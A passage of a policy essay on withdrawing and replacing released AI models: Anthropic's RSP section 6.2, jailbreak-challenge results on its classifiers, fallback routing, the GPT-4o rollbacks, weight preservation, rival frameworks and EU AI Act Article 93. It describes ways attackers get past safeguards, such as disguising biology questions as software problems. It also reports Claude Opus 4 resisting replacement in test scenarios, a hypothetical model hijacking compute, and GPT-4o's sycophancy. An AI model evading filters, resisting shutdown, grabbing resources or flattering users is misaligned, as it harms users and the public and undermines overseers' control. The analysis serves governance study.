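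Anthropic faced that question in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, notes that the company's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though with less confidence. When tests can no longer distinguish between models, the decision depends more on what staff believe about their own productivity.

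Anthropic redefined the threshold while its models were approaching it, and published an explanation with each revision. People often find the flaws in a definition only when they have to use it, so a correction would come at the same time as an excuse for avoiding the threshold. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell which one a revision is.

### When has an interim measure failed?

Suppose a company has accepted that its model is over the threshold and has put temporary filters in place. It might decide the filters have failed if somebody finds a jailbreak that works across a whole subject, if the filters catch a smaller share of dangerous requests than its target, or if somebody uses the model to attempt an attack. Section 6.2 didn't specify which of these tests to use. Because interim measures had to give the same assurance as the full ASL-3 standard, the best guide is how Anthropic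 judged whether it had met that standard.

Anthropic judged its safeguards by whether they stopped the most useful jailbreaks. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an attacker without expertise needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a single leaked answer matters little. The main concern is a "highly effective universal jailbreak", which gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a subject without making the model noticeably worse at answering them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the measures don't aim to stop narrower jailbreaks. The company recognised that someone might instead get a good plan in one short session, and it wasn't confident about how likely that was.

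Anthropic set no numerical target for the filters. It argued that nobody could quantify the risk from real-world statistics, so it read the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. Version 2.2 also set no pass mark for red-teaming, because the right mark would depend on how well the company monitored use and how fast it could fix a failure. That makes sense technically, since a weaker filter that engineers can fix in a day may be safer than a stronger one that nobody monitors. But it also lets a company respond to a failed test by pointing to its monitoring.

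The best figures on how long it takes to get past such filters come from a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version. Participants had to get past the filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50. In an earlier exercise, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

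Even the successful jailbreaks usually produced poorer answers than an unguarded model. Graders counted the correct details in each answer, and the jailbroken answers contained about 70 percent as many on average, though they scored slightly higher on one of the eight questions. Anthropic acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the gap probably overstates how much detail a patient attacker would lose.

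These results are encouraging, but they apply only loosely to the filters customers got. Anthropic warned that the released version might be less robust because it used smaller classifiers (the models that screen requests and answers) and was meant to block fewer legitimate questions. The challenge was about chemical weapons, but Anthropic said elsewhere that the filters protecting Opus 4 at launch covered only biological ones. Further testing before that launch found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which the company said it could fix.

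Whether filters that last 50 hours have held or failed depends on the version of the policy. Under the first version, world-class experts should fail to get information that significantly enables a catastrophe, even after at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic. Filters that let four people through all eight questions would arguably fail that test. Under version 2.2, attackers with realistic resources only had to be "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently. Four successes among 339 people who had already beaten the first question could well meet that standard. Fifty hours is little more than a working week, a short time for somebody planning a year-long project. The filters can hold off that person only if the company notices the breach and closes it before the attacker has collected enough answers.

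A company can't decide that a safeguard has failed while it believes the safeguard is working, so the quality of its monitoring matters a great deal. Anthropic's monitoring had a serious lapse. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and retrospectively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than low. Given the date of the disclosure, the gap must have begun by mid-September 2025, at least five months before Anthropic dropped the promise to withdraw. The gap may have been narrow, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have withdrawn anything.

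A numerical target for detection would make such lapses harder to miss, provided that somebody kept measuring. Among the companies that the Future of Life Institute compared, xAI had set a target that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. (It also set a limit of 1 in 2 for dishonest answers on a separate test called MASK.) An outsider with access to the internal test could check the model's score in an afternoon. But the institute found that xAI hadn't tied the target to any specific threat or said which safeguards would change if the model missed it. An average can also mislead. A model that answers 1 question in 20 at random is of little use to somebody who needs dozens of connected answers, but a model with the same average might consistently answer one person who has found a reliable way around its refusals.

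For weapons that might kill thousands, a real case of misuse would come too late to be the main criterion, even though waiting for one would avoid most of these arguments because the misuse would no longer be hypothetical. Attempts are likely to be rare, and a careful attacker would try to look like a student, so an absence of known cases is weak evidence that the filters work. A confirmed attempt should count as a failure if the model gave real help, but a company would need to act on less evidence than that.

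The time needed for repairs may be a more practical measure. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while a jailbreak that exposed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix and require new kinds of defence. The attacks that most worried the company would also take weeks or months. An interim measure that engineers can repair in a week may still provide enough protection after a breach, but if the repair would take as long as the attack, the company has no good reason to leave the model on sale in the meantime.

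## What withdrawing and replacing a model involves

Once the company in the invented case gives up on its filters, it has to withdraw a popular model from every customer and give them a weaker one. Anthropic's policy covered this in two sentences. A year earlier, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had described the process in far more detail, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks. The paper covers only models whose developers still control access.

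### From small limits to full shutdown

A deployment correction is any restriction a developer places on a model after releasing it. O'Brien and colleagues sorted these into five kinds, which a developer can combine. The table shows how each kind applies to the weapons coaching in the invented case.

| Correction | Examples | Effect on the coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking known abusers, or serving only approved customers | A blocklist stops only people the company already suspects. Serving a short list of approved customers would shut out nearly all attackers. |
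| Limits on frequency | Capping prompts per hour, or the number of users | An attacker with months to spare can wait. |
| Limits on abilities or features | Filtering answers, turning off fine-tuning, or reducing how much text the model can handle at once | Filters help until somebody gets past them, as the testers did. |
| Limits on uses | Banning high-stakes applications, or disconnecting the model from outside tools | Very little, because an attacker ignores the rules and coaching needs no tools. |
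| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market, cutting power to its servers, or destroying it | The coaching stops, unless somebody has a copy or the replacement can do it too. |

The shutdown category also includes a moratorium, under which the model stays off the market until independent reviewers approve its return. Section 6.2 had no comparable requirement and let Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the safeguards were ready.

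O'Brien and colleagues gave an example very close to what Anthropic later promised. If a developer found evidence that someone was using its model to design a dangerous new pathogen, it would call an emergency meeting and move most users to the previous generation of the model until it had fixed the problem. Only safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, would keep the newer one.

That exemption protects people who could be harmed if the model were suddenly withdrawn, but it also gives attackers a way to reach the model. In another of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company decides against keeping its approved customers connected because attackers could break into their accounts. Anthropic's clause had no exemption, which is safer against misuse but would disrupt an ambulance service that relied on the model and had no backup.

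### Four stages of a response

Most of the work in the paper's framework comes before anything goes wrong. During preparation, staff work out how people might misuse the model, set triggers for action and decide who may act on them. They also agree with important customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. During monitoring, they retest the released model, watch how people use it and sort real incidents from false alarms.

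The execution stage begins when the company confirms a real incident. The company alerts governments and other developers, tries to contain the damage, and then looks for a way to fix the cause. Containment can fail even if the company acts quickly, because withdrawing a model does not stop the spread of a pathogen design that a user has already shared. In the recovery stage, the company tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, compensates customers, and investigates why it missed the danger.

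Section 6.2 dealt mostly with carrying out a withdrawal or replacement. Anthropic's readiness exercises covered some of the preparation, but the policy didn't require customers to have a fallback, and a company can't arrange fallbacks for thousands of customers on the day it withdraws a model.

Speed also depends on who has the authority to act. One of the paper's scenarios begins at one in the morning, when a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for itself. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down without asking anyone. O'Brien and colleagues pointed to Toyota, where any worker on the line can stop production. Under section 6.2, the two people who approved interim measures were both senior officials. Their approval probably comes soon enough when biologists have spent weeks establishing what a model can do, but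 not when a model is doing more damage every minute.

### Why companies will hesitate

Withdrawing a model can break products that customers have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues expected this to damage the developer's reputation and drive customers to competitors, in some cases perhaps permanently. The developer could also face legal claims if its contracts guaranteed a minimum level of service and didn't reserve the right to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that contracts reserve this right and include exceptions to the service guarantees, so that the developer wouldn't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model early.

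A company may also doubt that withdrawal would achieve much. Its competitors might keep selling equally dangerous models, and models with published weights might soon catch up. The paper suggested that developers could share the losses through a mutual insurance club like the ones shipowners use, if the rules kept out free riders.

These problems grow as more people rely on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output was toxic, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made things up, after three days. Both companies acted before many customers had built anything on the models, so these cases are weak evidence of what a developer would do with a model that had been on sale for months.

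### Everywhere the model is running

A developer can most easily switch a model off in its own apps and its programming interface, or API, because it runs the servers. But a software firm that uses the API usually names a specific model in its code, so the firm's product stops working if the developer switches that model off without a replacement. If the developer redirects the firm's requests to an older model, the product may keep running but give worse results, or fail on documents too long for the older model.

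Cloud companies also sell access to models, sometimes from their own copy of the weights and sometimes by passing requests on to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to record who holds what and to require these partners by contract to carry out a withdrawal. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the ASL-3 standards, even if the partner had different safeguards. It also had the Responsible Scaling Officer check major contracts against the policy. Section 6.2 didn't mention partners, but a model would not have been withdrawn if customers could still buy access to it from a cloud company.

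At least some safeguards now extend to partners' services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. A partner that can apply the developer's filters can presumably also stop serving the model, though it still needs to be told of the decision to withdraw it and to act promptly.

The developer also has to withdraw fine-tuned versions of the model, which are easier to overlook. A customer may have paid to train a version on its own insurance claims or medical notes, and that version probably keeps most of the original's capabilities, including the dangerous one. The extra training consists of changes to the newer model's weights, so the customer can't simply transfer it to last year's model. Someone has to repeat the training on the older model.

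Internal deployment is the hardest to end completely. The company needs to run the withdrawn model to test the new filters, so a total ban would prevent the repairs that are supposed to allow its return. But a dozen testers on an isolated network need much less access than a research department that uses the model every day. A developer that promises to withdraw a model could also promise to limit internal access to this kind of testing. Outsiders have occasionally tried to control staff access. The US government's June 2026 order to suspend access to Fable 5, for example, covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

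Even if the company finds every copy of the model, some of its abilities may survive in other developers' models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way. A distilled model may be weaker than the original, but the company that withdrew the original has no control over it.

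### Why published weights can't be recalled

Once a model's weights are on the internet, people can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it can't delete copies that others have downloaded or stolen. Safeguards don't help for long either, since people can remove them with further training. Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the red-teaming that ASL-3 required.

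Cloud companies could still limit the harm. O'Brien and colleagues noted that most large-scale use of AI runs on rented data centres, whose owners could help the authorities trace who was running a dangerous model or refuse to host it. This might stop somebody from running thousands of copies at once, but it would do much less to stop one person seeking advice on a weapon, who needs only one copy and enough hardware to run it.

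A developer that publishes weights therefore can't honestly promise to withdraw the model, so it has to make its decision before release. It can instead promise to test more thoroughly or to keep a wider margin below the threshold.

### Finding a replacement

The replacement needs to be below the threshold, and an older model may not be. In the scenario where a model hijacks requests, the company also withholds its earlier models until it knows whether they would do the same. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allowed for withdrawing several generations at once. But if a company had to go back three generations, customers might not want the replacement.

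The company may also have retired the model it would need as a replacement. Anthropic retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number, according to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). In early 2025 it had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be comfortably below the weapons threshold. *Anthropic models*, a list on a personal website, showed Sonnet 3.7 as retired by September 2026, along with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Smaller models such as Haiku 4.5 were still in service, and one of them might have been weak enough to serve as the replacement, but customers used to the company's best model would have noticed that it was less capable.

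A company can bring back a retired model if it has kept the weights, though probably not immediately. Engineers have to load the model onto servers, make it work with current software, give it current protections against ordinary misuse, and test it again with current techniques.

The replacement then has to handle the withdrawn model's traffic. Withdrawing a model frees its servers, so there should be enough hardware if the older model runs on the same machines and needs no more computing power. But moving all the users takes time, and developers have little spare capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it intended to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity.

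A company could solve much of this by naming the replacement in advance. It would keep one older model running for a small share of its customers and retest that model whenever somebody found a new way to draw out dangerous abilities. This would cost money every month, but the company would know that the replacement worked before needing it.

### Partial replacement in Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic already replaces its strongest models with weaker ones for individual requests. When Fable 5 launched, classifiers checked what users asked. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It said that it told users whenever a fallback happened, and that more than 95 percent of sessions had none.

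Section 6.2 had listed the same technique, switching to a less capable model in one subject, among its interim measures. Anthropic first applied it broadly, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, and it preferred releasing the model early with overly broad safeguards to releasing it later with precise ones.

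Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a more complicated arrangement for two later models:

- Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hand riskier cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.
- Opus 5.5 hands sensitive biology requests, and some about building advanced AI models, to Opus 5.
- Both models refuse attempts to extract their internal reasoning, with no fallback.

After a switch, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. Software firms that use the API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, their customers' flagged requests are refused. Verified security and biology organisations can apply for access with fewer restrictions, much like the approved customers in the 2023 framework.

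Anthropic also limits which models can take over. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, listed Opus 4.8 in its testing software documentation as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5 at the time. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* later listed both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 for the updated model. So Anthropic and at least one of its partners already have much of what they need to move users to a named older model, including notices and billing rules.

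But a fallback protects people only when the classifier detects a dangerous request. Someone who disguises a biology question as a software problem, as the testers did in the invented case, still gets an answer from the stronger model. Full withdrawal is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on a classifier.

The weaker model may also be too capable to serve as a replacement. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 because it is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help an attacker as much. Section 6.2 was stricter, requiring the replacement to be below the capability threshold, not just weaker than the withdrawn model. Opus 5 has its own biology safeguards, so Anthropic evidently doesn't consider it harmless. It might be a good fallback while those safeguards hold and still not qualify as a replacement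 under the old promise.

The average fallback rate can also hide large effects on particular users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100 percent. Anyone whose work resembled that benchmark had in effect lost access to the new model, even though over 95 percent of sessions were unaffected.

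### Two changes to GPT-4o

OpenAI twice withdrew a version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025. These cases give some idea of how quickly a company can replace a model and how users might respond, though neither involved a dangerous capability.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company realised by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

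In the terms of section 6.2, OpenAI used an interim measure and then replaced the model, all within about two days of recognising the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first, and paying users later on 29 April. Carrying out a replacement therefore needn't take weeks, even for a very large service.

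This was an easy case, though, because the previous version had been in use only days earlier. It was still maintained, familiar to users and able to handle the load, and few users had built anything on the update. OpenAI also didn't have to determine whether the older version shared some hidden ability with the update. A company withdrawing a model after four months would have none of these advantages.

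Before OpenAI launched the update it later rolled back, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched it anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong. Users' opinions would be an even worse guide to a dangerous capability, because a model that is better at biology will please nearly everyone who asks it about biology.

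The second case began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI intended GPT-5 to be a single system that adjusted how long it spent on each question, so that people wouldn't have to choose between models. Software firms could still use GPT-4o through the API, but many ChatGPT users were angry. Some had built their working routines around the old model, and others missed its personality. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have it back, and the company soon restored it.

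These users were getting a newer model that did better on most tests, and OpenAI still gave in to their complaints. A company that had withdrawn a dangerous model would be giving its users a worse one. It could expect at least as many complaints, but it couldn't settle them by reversing the decision. Explaining the reason might reduce the complaints, since people who want a friendlier chatbot may accept a loss to prevent a pandemic, though OpenAI's experience isn't evidence of whether they would.

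### Deleting weights or preserving them

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covered future models that its staff used significantly. Version 2.2 of its safety policy was still in force, and under section 6.2 the company would delete a model's weights if it couldn't store them securely enough. The announcement made no exception for that situation, so the two promises conflicted there for almost four months.

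Anthropic gave several reasons for preserving models: some users value particular ones, researchers want to study old ones, and models might conceivably have preferences that matter morally. Another reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when it had no other option, its aversion to shutdown led it to act harmfully. Anthropic hoped that models would be less likely to do this if retirement didn't mean deletion. If that's right, a standing threat to delete weights could make some models slightly more dangerous, though the evidence comes from invented situations.

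In an ordinary withdrawal, a company can easily keep both a promise to withdraw the model and a promise to preserve its weights, because it needs a copy anyway if it wants to bring the model back. Preserving weights also helps with replacement, because the company can return an older model to service.

The two promises conflict only if the company can't protect the weights. Deleting every working copy and keeping one encrypted copy in an offline vault wouldn't resolve the conflict. If that copy were secure enough to meet the ASL-3 standard, storing it would count as an interim measure, and the company wouldn't have to delete anything. Keeping a less secure copy would break the promise to delete. Section 6.2 required deletion only where safe preservation had failed, and at that point Anthropic couldn't have kept both promises for a released model.

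Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to delete a withdrawn model. A model in service has to run on many servers connected to the internet, whereas a withdrawn one can be stored on a single disconnected machine, which is much easier to guard. Anthropic could therefore have made both promises sincerely, expecting never to need the deletion clause. But the clause existed for the unlikely case that deletion was necessary, and a reader in December 2025 couldn't have known which promise would then take priority.

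A longer-lasting promise to preserve weights would make deletion even harder. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggested that others could take over the weights until it was safe to release them. Each new custodian would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and would have to cooperate if the weights ever needed deleting. The contradiction ended in February 2026, when Anthropic's new policy took effect without section 6.2.

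## What other developers promise and what the law can require

The invented company withdrew its model because it had copied Anthropic's policy. If it had copied another large developer's policy, it could probably have kept selling the model while its engineers continued to patch the filters. European law might still have forced the model off the market. The laws in California and New York mostly require developers to keep promises they write themselves.

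### Six policies compared

OpenAI set out its current rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers Google DeepMind's models, and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026, and xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 June 2026. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is the oldest, from February 2025.

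The table compares what these companies have said about models that customers already use. The entries for xAI and Microsoft give their 2025 policies' clauses on stopping a system. Both companies have since reissued those policies.

| Developer and date of wording | Trigger | What happens to a released model | Who decides | Are released models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | The remaining risk is above an acceptable level. | Staff reassess the model and "mitigate and contain" incidents. Withdrawal isn't mentioned. | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Yes for reassessment, but the rule against deploying is written for launches. |
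| Google, April 2026 | The model reaches a critical capability level and the remaining risk isn't acceptable. | Google follows a response plan, usually based on more safeguards. The rules for accepting risk don't mention withdrawal. | An internal governance body | Yes, "both before and after deployment" |
| Meta, April 2026 | The model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. | Meta updates its public report "promptly", and safeguards "may be re-evaluated". | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Partly. The decision rules are about launches. |
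| xAI, August 2025 | Leaving the system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. | xAI temporarily shuts the system down. | xAI | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. | Microsoft will "pause development and deployment". | Executive officers or their delegates | Unclear |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Pre-deployment evaluations" show that the model has reached a threshold. | The threshold rule states nothing. | Amazon | New models only |

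Amazon's rule would not have helped in the invented case. Amazon promises that a model that reaches a threshold in tests before launch "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". The invented company's model passed its tests in March, and the biologists discovered the problem in July. Because the rule depends on tests before launch, it would not apply even if every further day of sales counted as a deployment without appropriate measures. METR counted Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, which is fair only if halting includes refusing to launch.

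OpenAI pays more attention to what happens after launch. It treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may bring out more. When it approves a model, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for approval might no longer hold. If it later has good grounds to think those reasons have been "materially undermined", it does a new risk assessment and updates its safety report on the model, at least for models subject to the EU's AI Act. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, though it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

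The biologists' discovery would therefore have led to a reassessment at OpenAI, but what would have happened next is less clear. If the remaining risk is too high, a model "is not deployed" until OpenAI adds measures that sufficiently reduce it. That wording leaves the same doubt about released models as the Seoul commitments did. OpenAI is free to switch a model off to contain an incident, but it hasn't promised to.

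Google's process also continues after launch, but Google promises a full capability assessment only before a model's first release, and again for a later version that has become materially more capable. In the invented case, the model hadn't changed, only the biologists' technique for questioning it. Google says it learns from monitoring released models, so it might well notice the problem through monitoring. It would then judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, partly by considering what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a competitor's model offered the same coaching with fewer filters, Google could conclude that its own added little risk and keep selling it. OpenAI has a similar option to adjust its requirements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

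ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, says Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Anthropic's section 6.2 didn't require this. A government that knew of the danger could put pressure on the company or use whatever legal powers it had. But Google only "aims" to tell the authorities, and it decides whether the risk is material.

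Under its policy, Meta will develop or deploy a model that would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario only once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". After launch, its clearest duty is to report. For example, Meta would update its public report on a model that was involved in a major incident or that it had moved from a closed service to an open release. Meta publishes the weights of some of its models, and for those, reporting may be all it can do after launch.

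Microsoft wrote in 2025 that if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce, it would pause development and deployment until its methods could reduce it enough. "Pause deployment" seems to cover models already in use, but a company could also satisfy it just by cancelling its next launch. xAI said more explicitly that it would shut a system down completely if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, and would keep it off until it had developed a more targeted response.

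xAI's version was in one respect stronger than Anthropic's, because the company didn't have to try interim measures first. But its trigger was much harder to meet. Anthropic had to act once it could no longer show that a model was below a capability threshold, whereas xAI had to conclude that a catastrophe had become more likely and that nothing justified the increase. "Unjustifiably" leaves room to weigh the danger against the benefits of the service, or against what competitors already sell. xAI also promised no replacement model. It has published two new versions of its policy since then, on 31 December 2025 and 30 June 2026, so anyone relying on that sentence has had to check twice within a year whether it still applied.

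At all six companies, the decision-makers work for the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, welcomed several of Google's changes but criticized the new governance section as thin and the policy for still relying on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. The same criticisms could apply to section 6.2.

A written promise is also a poor guide to how careful a company is overall. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, although it had described a full shutdown a year earlier. Anthropic received the highest overall grade five months after dropping its promise to withdraw models. The index grades many things besides promises about released models, so these results don't make such promises worthless, but a promise of this kind would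 have been a poor sole basis for choosing a developer.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI may yet change its answer. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties, while its older *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, also covers practices that go beyond them. The older policy has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level. This mattered little while no model was close to that level, but on 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached it in cybersecurity.

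By then OpenAI was already preparing a new version of the policy, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The training guidelines it published that day in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* call for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can continue. This would catch some dangerous models before anyone outside the company used them, but it doesn't settle what happens to a model that customers already have.

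OpenAI's leaders then proposed rules for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

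They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity would be almost useless for deciding whether to withdraw a released model. It depends on the model's weights and the test text, so a model launched in March would get the same score in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. These improvements can push a released model over a threshold, and only the other evaluations could detect that.

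### The European Commission's power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. It may do so even if the company has promised nothing in advance. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026.

The Act uses "withdraw" more narrowly than Anthropic did. Its definitions are written for AI systems, not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market, while recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it or disabling it for them. If the same definitions apply to models, the Commission would have to ask for a recall to achieve what Anthropic called de-deployment. A withdrawal alone might leave existing customers with access, much as Anthropic's first policy would have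 done.

The Commission would normally take several steps first:

- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.
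- It can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.
- It has to give the developer a chance to respond, usually with at least ten working days to do so, though it can move faster in an emergency.

The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 doesn't explicitly require an evaluation before a withdrawal or recall. The Commission can ask for new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the only stated condition for a withdrawal or recall is that the request be necessary and appropriate. If the Commission recalled a popular model without evaluating it, it would have a hard time defending the decision in court, so I expect it would do the evaluation anyway.

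A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could be up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access for an evaluation, supplies misleading information or breaches its other duties under this part of the Act.

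The fine is a serious penalty, although a company that earned most of its revenue from one model might lose more by withdrawing the model than by paying. A fined company could also lose customers because of the public finding that it had defied a regulator over a dangerous product.

The power under Article 93 covers only the European market, so a developer could recall a model in the EU and continue to sell it in the United States. The article doesn't require the developer to give customers a replacement, and a recall can't retrieve weights that have already been published. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

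In the invented case, the Commission would probably have acted too late to make a difference. Only the company's staff knew about the problem for the first four of the eight weeks before the withdrawal. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a worrying result in a company's laboratory may not count as one if nobody has been harmed. The Commission would be more useful against a company that had known about a problem for months and done nothing.

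### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers some of what the Act leaves out. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those that don't sign have to show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

Signatories to its chapter on safety and security agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", or keep it off the market if it hasn't been released. They must also add safeguards and then assess the risks again before proceeding.

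This is closer to section 6.2 than anything in the table, and most of the companies in the table agreed to it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign. So when Anthropic removed its own promise in February 2026, it was still committed under the European code to withdraw models in some circumstances.

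The Code covers more dangers than section 6.2 did, including cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. It applies to a model's use as well as its sale. It also requires a company to act when a risk is about to become unacceptable, so the company shouldn't wait for the last filter to fail.

But each signatory to the Code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under section 6.2, Anthropic had to compare an interim measure with a published standard, however loosely. Under the Code, a company could look at filters that outside testers had beaten twice and decide that the risk was still acceptable because an attacker would need weeks to collect enough answers. The Commission can evaluate the model and disagree. "As necessary" also allows a signatory to try restrictions first, with no deadline for giving up on them.

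The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of the safety policy that the Code requires, includes the rule against deploying a model whose risks are too high but omits the options to withdraw or recall one. OpenAI remains committed to the full text of the Code, so a customer planning for the loss of a model would do better to read the Code than the summary.

### California, New York and Illinois

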